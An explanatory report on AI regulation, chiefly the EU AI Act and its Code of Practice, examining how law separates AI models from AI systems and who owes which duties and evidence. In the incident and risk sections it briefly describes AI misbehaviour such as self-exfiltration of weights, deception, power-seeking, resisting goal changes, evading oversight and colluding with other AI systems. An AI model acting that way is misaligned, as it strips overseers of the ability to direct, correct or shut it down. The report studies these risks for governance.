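# Models and Systems as Regulated Units in AI Law and Standards

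## Models, systems and the companies behind them

Legislators and standards bodies in many countries now write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and whatever those rules attach duties to is called the regulated unit. It may be an AI model, which is a set of trained numbers (parameters, most of them called weights) together with the architecture needed to run them. It may be an AI system, which is one or more models plus the interface, instructions, filters and other parts that connect them to users or to an environment. Some laws attach duties to a product or to a use such as hiring, and others to the company that trains the largest models. Who has to produce evidence about how an AI behaves, and what that evidence is about, depends on the unit chosen.

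Suppose a company trains a language model and offers it, with the same weights, in three ways. Anyone can download the weights. Paying customers can use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to the company's machines, where filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants and sells the tool to employers.

A regulator who downloads a model's open weights gets a large file and must supply the software to run it. They can then test the model as hard as they like, but no one can repair the copies already in circulation. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company warns that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that want the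 safeguards OpenAI puts around its own products may have to build them themselves.

With the API, by contrast, the regulator sees only answers, and a test result may become outdated whenever the company adjusts a filter, but the company in charge can switch the service off. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had launched in June 2026, and later restored it.

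The hiring tool is the version an applicant would most want tested, for instance by submitting the same CV under different names. It is also the hardest version to assign blame for, because a skewed ranking could come from the model's weights, the software firm's instructions or the employer's settings. Testing cannot settle which of the three companies should be held responsible, because that is a legal question.

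Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, which changes its parameters or adds to them. A system prompt is a standing text instruction, such as "rank these applicants by relevant experience", that the model receives with each user's request. It does not change the model's parameters. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model pursue a goal over many steps by giving it memory, tools or a way of planning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a model and a system with OpenAI's products: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

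Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which lawmakers write as a power of ten. Developers do not always publish it in that form. OpenAI, for example, reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and converting that into operations requires an estimate of how much of the chips' peak speed was used. Because rewriting a prompt or adding a filter does not change training compute, the measure is convenient for a statute about models but nearly useless for describing the hiring tool.

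The terms for the companies also differ between legal and technical writing. In EU law, the provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority in a professional activity, which here is the employer. Technical writers often use "deployer" for a different company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses it for the entity that operates a system and serves it to users, a description that better fits the software firm. A reader who applies the technical meaning to a legal text will assign the employer's duties to the wrong company.

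### Where the definitions came from

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) studied what official and academic writers have meant by the two terms. They manually reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents published up to October 2025, including the main ones from the EU, the United States and China. They also searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers from this search and kept 37. Across both searches, they found 83 definitions of AI system and related terms and 43 of AI model.

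The exact ratio may be off because definitions found in both searches were counted twice, many entries paraphrase one another, and the academic search covered only English. Still, the gap is wide, and Sun and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that governments spent years discussing systems and few needed to define a model.

Most of the official definitions derive from one textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by way of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI principles many governments have borrowed from. In the textbook, an agent perceives through sensors and acts through actuators. Some agents also keep a model of the world to work out things they cannot observe, such as food spoiling in a closed fridge. The model only makes predictions, and another part of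 the agent decides what to do.

The OECD kept this picture in 2019. Its expert group described a system as sensors and actuators connected by an "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs, and defined a model as an "actionable representation" of the system's surroundings. In 2022 the OECD simplified the scheme and replaced the operational logic in the diagram with "AI model". The accompanying text still defined a model as a representation, but also described models as interacting with their environment. Sun and colleagues reject that description because a model's output can inform an action, but another part of the system has to carry it out.

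A 2024 OECD memorandum describes a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". Sun and colleagues find five different descriptions of a model in the document. The broadest covers any function from inputs to outputs. It therefore includes the decision rule of a "model-free" learning agent, which is called that because it has no model of the world.

In five years, the meaning of "model" had shifted from something like a map that the rest of the system uses to the part that produces the system's output. The newer sense fits large language models better. Initial training makes such a model a rough representation of its training text. Fine-tuning makes it a less accurate one, because a well-behaved assistant produces far less offensive language than its training data contains, but nobody considers the assistant less of a model.

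Other bodies borrowed from the OECD at different points. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022 cites the OECD's 2019 work in its description of a system's life cycle, but keeps an older general definition of "model" from other ISO standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted its 2023 definition of an AI system from both the OECD's work and the ISO/IEC standard. The European Commission started from the OECD's 2019 wording when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The final Act of 2024 converged on the OECD's revised text, which the OECD had drafted with the Brussels negotiations in mind.

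Sun and colleagues see a mismatch here, and they seem right. The OECD was writing a description, and its 2024 memorandum deliberately leaves liability and responsibility aside. The EU adopted much of the same vocabulary for a law that gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so it needs a boundary between models and systems.

### A test for what belongs to the model

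Sun and colleagues propose a test for separating the model from the rest of an AI system, which can be applied to a product part by part. They draw three criteria from the OECD's 2024 wording: the part is core to making inferences, its parameters change during training, and they usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduce these to two, so that a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The model also includes the architecture, because parameters cannot produce anything without a specification of how to apply them.

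The hiring tool's weights pass this test easily. They pass as a single model even if the model is a "mixture of experts" like gpt-oss-120b, because the pieces work together on one answer and nobody designed them to run separately. In gpt-oss-120b, each expert block holds 128 small networks, and a router picks four of them for each fragment of text. Suppose that, to save money, the software firm fine-tuned the model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that attaches to the frozen original. The adapter also passes, so on this test the firm has changed the model even though the original file is unaltered.

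The system prompt is not part of the model, because it is text. (Sun and colleagues waver over whether a prompt is a component of the system, but the answer doesn't change this result.) The database from which the tool retrieves CVs and job descriptions is a component of the system, but it is not part of the model because it holds data that the tool looks up at the time of use. Sun and colleagues do place training data within the scope of the model, since it shaped the parameters. Temperature, a setting that affects which word the tool picks next, is not part of the model because it is neither a component nor trained. A filter made of hand-written rules is a component of the system but not part of the model.

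The test helps clarify the dispute over Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company. A 2022 settlement in the United States restricted access to the company's database of faceprints, which in Sun and colleagues' terms is a component of the system. It did not restrict the model, the recognition algorithm, which Clearview could still sell without the database. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints as biometric data still tied to identifiable people, and Clearview may not operate there. The test shows that the settlement and these regulators acted on different objects. It does not settle whether a faceprint is biometric data, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it does.

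The boundary between model and system also does not track what makes an AI behave as it does. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to adjust their reasoning effort according to a phrase in the system prompt. It reports that gpt-oss-120b, with the same weights and no tools, scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. On one test of health conversations, the two settings scored 90.6% and 89.9%, so the effect of configuration can vary greatly with the property being measured. Any score for a model therefore applies to a particular configuration of it. In 2025 a Shanghai court took a similar view of what causes a model's behavior when it convicted two app developers over explicit output from a language model they had not built.

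The test gives an uncertain answer for trained filters. Many filters are small neural networks with trained parameters, and Sun and colleagues' table counts filters as part of the model "in some cases", but elsewhere they class output filters and guardrails as system-level components. Their rule for adapters and experts may resolve this, since a classifier that can do its job alone looks more like a second model inside the same system. Companies use other labels. Anthropic describes the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 as "separate AI systems". When they detect a request about cybersecurity, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer instead. Under the test, the product customers buy under one model's name is a system containing several models.

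Sun and colleagues also leave open whether a system includes the tools used by an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by taking actions with little supervision. If the hiring tool could send emails and search the web, the mail server and the search engine would belong to other companies, and it seems odd to call them parts of the hiring tool. Yet a test that left them out would miss much of what the hiring tool can do. Users may also add the tools themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of people who used a scaffolding program called AutoGPT to chain requests to GPT-4 and give it tools. They turned a model behind an API into something closer to an agent, which OpenAI had not built. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, find that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread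 across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable or secure.

### Alignment duties and alignment evidence

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity of a model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A propensity is what an AI tends to do, rather than what it can do. The definition covers both models and systems but does not specify whose intentions count.

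Few statutes use the word "alignment", so a broad definition is useful for comparing them. An alignment duty here is any legal duty that concerns whether an AI behaves as its developer, its users or the law intend, such as a rule against discriminatory rankings in hiring software. Alignment evidence is anything offered to show how the AI tends to behave, such as test results, logs or an audit.

A duty may apply to a configured system when the available evidence is about the model inside it. For example, an employer may have a duty concerning the hiring tool, but its best evidence may be the model developer's published tests, which the developer ran without the software firm's prompt or database of CVs. Those tests evaluated the same weights in a different configuration. Whether the results also apply to the hiring tool depends on what the tests measured.

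Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 goes to a small group of approved users with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes their successors as "two configurations" of one language model. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5, found a low level of misbehaviour such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because it uses the same model. The inference is reasonable for the more than 95% of Fable sessions in which no classifier intervenes. In the rest, a different model answers some of the requests. Anthropic had assessed that model too, with a similar result, but a seller whose fallback model was untested could not make the same argument.

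Evidence about misuse is much less transferable between the two. Anthropic reports that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, in tests where nobody tried to evade them. That result applies to Fable 5 as configured and would not hold for Mythos 5, which approved users get without the cybersecurity safeguards.

A regulator can also act against a system when the problem lies in the underlying model. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in Italy, partly because it found no proper legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The service returned the following month with fuller disclosures and new rights for users. Sun and colleagues point out that the order applied to the service, although the disputed data had already shaped the model's parameters, and that OpenAI did not say publicly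 whether it had removed or isolated any of that data.

Some evidence is about the company rather than the weights or a system. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned private copies to see how dangerous an attacker could make the model in biology, chemistry and hacking. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. These were tests of ability, though a company could review tests of propensity in the same way. Outsiders can try the experiment on the released weights, but they cannot see the group's deliberations. A record of who reviewed the results and what they decided is evidence about OpenAI as an organisation, and under a law that regulates the company, such a record may be most of what a regulator receives.

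## The EU AI Act: one set of duties for models, another for systems

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and systems, but the European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, covered only systems. The Commission designed it as a product-safety law, and most obligations for a system depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This approach works for software sold to score loan applications but works badly for a large language model, whose developer may not know whether a customer will use it to write recipes or rank CVs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations and left them comparatively vague.

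The European Commission gives several reasons for placing duties on the companies that make such models. A single model can become a component of many systems, so the firms that build those systems need to know what it can and cannot do before they can meet their own obligations. Developers also train these models on enormous amounts of data, some of it under copyright. The most capable models may also present systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to models of that kind. This risk could exist whatever product the model is used in, and the Act imposes additional duties to address it.

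### What the definitions separate

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may or may not adapt after deployment. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems.

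The Act never defines "AI model". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, lists 70 definitions, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation". The definition of a general-purpose AI model starts from "an AI model" and adds properties.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's articles, comes closest to a definition, and the European Commission relies on it in its published answers to common questions. According to the recital, models are essential components of systems but are not systems themselves, and they become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Under Recital 100, a system that incorporates a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose only if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot for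 any topic would qualify, but a tool that only ranks applicants would not, even if it used the same model.

An interface is a weak basis for distinguishing models from systems. A model behind an API usually comes with the developer's filters, which Sun and colleagues mostly count as parts of the system. But the European Commission counts supply through an API as one way of placing a model on the market, alongside downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. A developer that sells API access may therefore have supplied both a model and a system.

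Some of the Act's other definitions still reflect its original focus on systems. "Training data" means data for training an AI *system* by fitting its learnable parameters, although technically the parameters belong to the model. "Serious incident" refers only to the malfunction of a system, so the European Commission has said it will apply the definition to models too. In its view, providers of systemic-risk models must report incidents such as theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

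The Commission also had to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. It treats everything a developer makes from the same large initial training run as a single model, including later versions sold under new names, because it could not find a good way to separate significant changes from minor ones. Other rules apply when a different company makes the changes. The single-model rule gives developers certainty, but later training can alter a model's propensities considerably, so one regulated model may cover several versions that behave differently.

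### Thresholds and duties

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test for whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computation is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

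The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher and appears in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. It generally cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that safeguards make systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The classification therefore depends mainly on a model's capabilities and how widely it is used, and a developer cannot avoid it by showing that the model tends to behave well.

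OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls between the two thresholds. OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, or 7.6 billion chip-seconds. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format most common in training, so the total is at most about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. It is likely lower, since chips rarely run near their peak. But the Commission also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, and OpenAI's training figure may leave that out.

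Article 53 applies to general-purpose models at every level of capability. It requires their providers to produce:

- technical documentation for the authorities, covering how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found;
- separate documentation for firms that build systems on the model;
- a policy on complying with copyright law;
- a public summary of the training content.

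A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence need not produce either set of documentation, unless the model presents systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A voluntary Code of Practice details what a provider should test and report.

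Chapter III applies to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and others are for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment and law enforcement. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure appropriate accuracy and robustness. They must assess the system against these requirements before selling it, usually without an outside assessor, and most must then register it in an EU database. They must also monitor its performance throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents within 15 days at most. Most AI systems are subject to none of these duties, and an estimate from the time of the proposal put the share with no requirements under the Act at 85%.

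Articles 5 and 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 50 sets transparency duties. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Article 5 bans practices such as manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm, or inferring employees' emotions at work.

In 2026 lawmakers added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to generate such material, or one whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible, if that system's safeguards are inadequate. The bans formally apply to systems, but an authority enforcing them may have to examine how the model inside a system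 was trained. They are among the most direct alignment duties in the Act, because they specify what a system must reliably not do.

### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Suppose the software firm from the earlier example builds its applicant-ranking tool on another company's model, which took more than 10^25 operations to train. The firm accesses the model through an API and sells the tool under its own name to an employer in the EU. Recruitment is one of the listed high-risk uses, so once Chapter III applies, the duties and the evidence divide as follows.

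| Company | Role under the Act | What it owes | What evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Articles 53 and 55: documentation for authorities and for the software firm, copyright policy, training summary, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The weights, training records and its own tests of the model |
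| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Chapter III: risk management, data checks, logs, oversight features, accuracy, conformity assessment, registration, monitoring; Article 50 where it applies | The prompt and filters, tests of the finished tool, and whatever the model company passes on |
| Employer | Deployer | Human oversight by competent staff, following the software firm's instructions | Real applications, the rankings and its own hiring decisions |

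The model company has to give the software firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, this documentation includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and input formats, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of its data. The Commission does not list evaluation results, which belong in the documentation that the model company gives the authorities only on request. The software firm may therefore learn much more about how to connect the model than about how it tends to behave.

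The Act also does not clearly oblige the model company to find out whether its model favours some applicants over others. Systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights, but the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to detect and correct bias, and Article 4a, which lawmakers added in 2026, allows them to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where they strictly need it to meet that duty. The article extends this permission to model providers, but the extension expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

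The software firm can still submit the same CV under different names, and if the rankings differ, it can change its prompt and try again. It cannot inspect the weights or the training data, so it may never find out why the problem arose or whether the next version of the model will bring it back.

National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, have somewhat better access. They can demand the software firm's documentation and datasets, but the firm can only provide what it has. If a regulator cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must then supply any information it considers relevant, within 30 days. Osborne Clarke's text gives the software firm no equivalent right, although Gardhouse and colleagues note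 that such firms can complain to the AI Office about a model provider.

If the firm had used gpt-oss-120b instead, the open-source exemption would probably have freed OpenAI from documenting the model for anyone. But the firm would have had the weights and could have run any test it had the resources to run.

### One supervisor when one company makes both

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk systems so that technical standards would be ready first. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment tool, and 2 August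 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

Lawmakers wrote the duties on models last and did not delay them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers, although those with models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For 16 months, the model company in the example can have enforceable duties while the software firm has none under Chapter III.

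The Omnibus also changed who supervises some AI systems. In general, the AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models and national authorities oversee systems. The 2024 text already gave the AI Office powers over a system whose provider had also developed the model. The AI Office now has sole authority over such systems, including those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, and it can inspect premises and impose fines. Lawmakers made exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

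The AI Office would therefore supervise a recruitment tool sold by the model company, while a national authority would supervise an identical tool with the same weights sold by the software firm, even though the same duties would apply to both. An employer using either tool would still answer to the national authority, unless the employer belonged to the provider's group.

Lawmakers still separate models from systems, since both sets of duties survive. The Commission presented the change as a way to reduce fragmentation for companies that develop both. But fragmented supervision would matter much less if an authority could judge a system without knowing much about the model inside it. When one company makes both, it holds the evidence about both, and lawmakers decided that one authority should examine it. When two companies make them, the system depends on the model just as much, but the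 national authority has to rely on information requests. The supervisor can also change without any technical change. If the model company bought the software firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the recruitment tool that day.

The exceptions reflect a different judgement, that for a bank or a court, knowledge of the sector matters more than knowledge of the model. The AI Office's capacity is also a practical concern. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had about 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, only some of which work on enforcement.

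### AI agents

The European Commission sees no need for a separate legal category for AI agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, so it is also a system. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to it. The transparency rules also apply if it interacts with people, and Chapter III applies if its use is high-risk. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate it as presenting systemic risk. The Commission describes these views as preliminary.

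Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act covers most agents, but they argue that it is poorly suited to them. The Act relies on someone being able to identify the risks of a model or system when it goes on the market and assign them to a particular company. But an agent's behavior depends on the tools and permissions it receives later and on the people around it. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. If it was the same system, the difference came largely from its surroundings, and testing the weights alone would not have revealed it.

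The Act's performance standards raise a similar problem. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. An assessor can measure an image classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance need, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to compare its decisions with.

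Many of the duties that apply to an agent depend on whether it counts as high-risk, and even simpler systems can be difficult to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues mention a 2023 study, done before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 propose presuming that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

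An employer might instead skip the recruitment tool and ask a general office agent to rank its applicants. If the agent's vendor has properly excluded this use, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, because Article 25 gives that role to whoever changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. The vendor would then normally have to disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system in this way. The employer could therefore have all of a provider's duties without a right to the evidence needed to fulfil them.

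The criticism is slightly overstated, because the Act does not treat what it regulates as entirely fixed. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models also test them with tools and scaffolding. But the monitoring duty applies only once a system counts as high-risk, and the testing concerns only large-scale risks. An ordinary office agent may trigger neither, so its regulation depends on its intended purpose, a concept that proved inadequate for general-purpose models. Companies that supply an agent's tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, are generally neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mostly on contracts to cover them.

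### A biology model outside both levels

Agents usually fall under both sets of rules, but ESM3, a model for designing proteins, seems to fall under neither. Biohub's *ESM3* describes it as the first generative model to work with the sequence, structure and function of proteins at the same time. A user gives a partial description of a protein, such as some of its amino acids or its intended function, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*).

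Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine whether the Act's model rules apply to ESM3. Recital 98 suggests that they might, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training (learning by predicting missing parts of the data) as general. ESM3 meets that description and can do many different things with proteins. However, the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, on the grounds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more widely than any other kind of output. They also list models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that are too narrow. Qureshi and colleagues conclude, reluctantly, that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model on the Commission's reading.

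Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute 1.07 × 10^24 training operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is the one that anyone can download. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters when the amount of training data stays the same, so the small version would have needed about a seventieth as much, or 1.5 × 10^22 operations, well below the test's threshold of 10^23. The error affects Qureshi and colleagues' argument because the downloadable version, which worries them most, probably fails both the computational and language parts of the test, while the large version fails only the language part.

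The Commission cannot easily fill the gap by designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, because only general-purpose models can be designated. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, does mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, and Recital 110 refers to models that lower the barriers to developing weapons. But a specialised model cannot be designated even if it handles gene sequences better than a general language model that could be. The rules for systems do not fill the gap either, because protein design is not a listed high-risk use, and the Act places no safety duties on specialised models as such.

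How much this matters depends on how dangerous ESM3 is, and there is little evidence about that. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that their judgements are subjective and based on documentation rather than experiments, and that getting materials and laboratory access remains a serious obstacle. Other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the risk.

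Qureshi and colleagues would close the gap by having the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. The Commission could do this without new legislation, though a court might disagree with its reading of the Act. They also consider amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any sufficiently dangerous model, general or not. That would take longer but address the problem directly, because a model's danger in biology has little to do with its ability to perform unrelated tasks.

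## The EU Code of Practice: what a model provider must test and report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it and reduce its risks, but does not specify which tests are enough. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over about nine months and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters cover the transparency and copyright duties in Article 53, and the 40-page third chapter covers safety and security.

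Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems". They add that a provider should still consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. Much of the evidence the chapter requires is therefore about systems.

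### Who signed, and what signing does

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board have endorsed as adequate. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the benefit of signing as a presumption of conformity, but the Code's stated objectives include a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the law. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

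The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models present systemic risk. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only that chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", and that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act (Euronews, 2025).

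### The framework and the list of risks

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. It sets out when the company will run quick tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what protections each level of risk would require. It also forecasts when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year. The public usually sees less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code, and also serves as the framework that California requires.

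The framework must also state who in the company is responsible for what. Samwald and colleagues divide the work into overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate. They give an example of an arrangement that counts as sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this division of work because it most needs clarification, and provides a checklist. This information describes the organisation and does not show how any particular model behaves.

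The company then identifies the systemic risks from a particular model. It draws up its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Whatever that produces, it must also assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
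- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of such risks under three headings. An affordance here is something that a model's configuration or surroundings make possible.

| Source of risk | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking, long-term planning, using tools, recognising a test, evading human oversight |
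| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, lawlessness, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, ease of removing guardrails, number of users |

A company can investigate the first two headings by testing a model, although the results will vary with the model's configuration. Many entries under the third describe how the model is deployed rather than its weights. In the recruitment example, the software firm decides whether the tool can send emails, and the employer decides how closely anyone checks the rankings.

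Two of the ten propensities, misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, are explicitly about alignment. Several others concern it just as directly, including tendencies to use capabilities in harmful ways, to collude, and to seek power or resist changes to the model's goals. So does lawlessness, which the Code defines as acting without reasonable regard for other people's legally protected interests or for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Discriminatory bias also counts if alignment includes behaving as the law intends. Unreliable performance and poor coordination with other AI systems have more to do with competence. Hallucination probably does too, but its entry also covers a tendency to obscure sources of information, which sounds more like dishonesty.

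Loss of control, one of the four specified risks, means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Misalignment is one possible cause, along with deception, self-replication and a model's autonomous creation of other AI systems. A chatbot that ignores half of an instruction is slightly misaligned, but this alone would not amount to loss of control, because its developer can still retrain it or switch it off. The risk depends not only on a model's weights but also on which machines the model can reach, what permissions people have given it and whether anyone is watching, since these affect whether people can shut it down.

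### Testing a model with the tools it will have

Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a signatory could argue that capability tests are enough for some risks. That argument would be weak for loss of control, since several of the causes the Code lists, such as deception and power-seeking, depend partly on what a model tends to do.

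Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full range of what it can do or tends to do. Testers might fine-tune the model, improve its prompt, give it more computing time or add scaffolding. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. It must also reproduce the way people are likely to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. A company works out the likely uses from the integrations it is planning or considering for the model. It must also consider integrations that it knows people use with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model.

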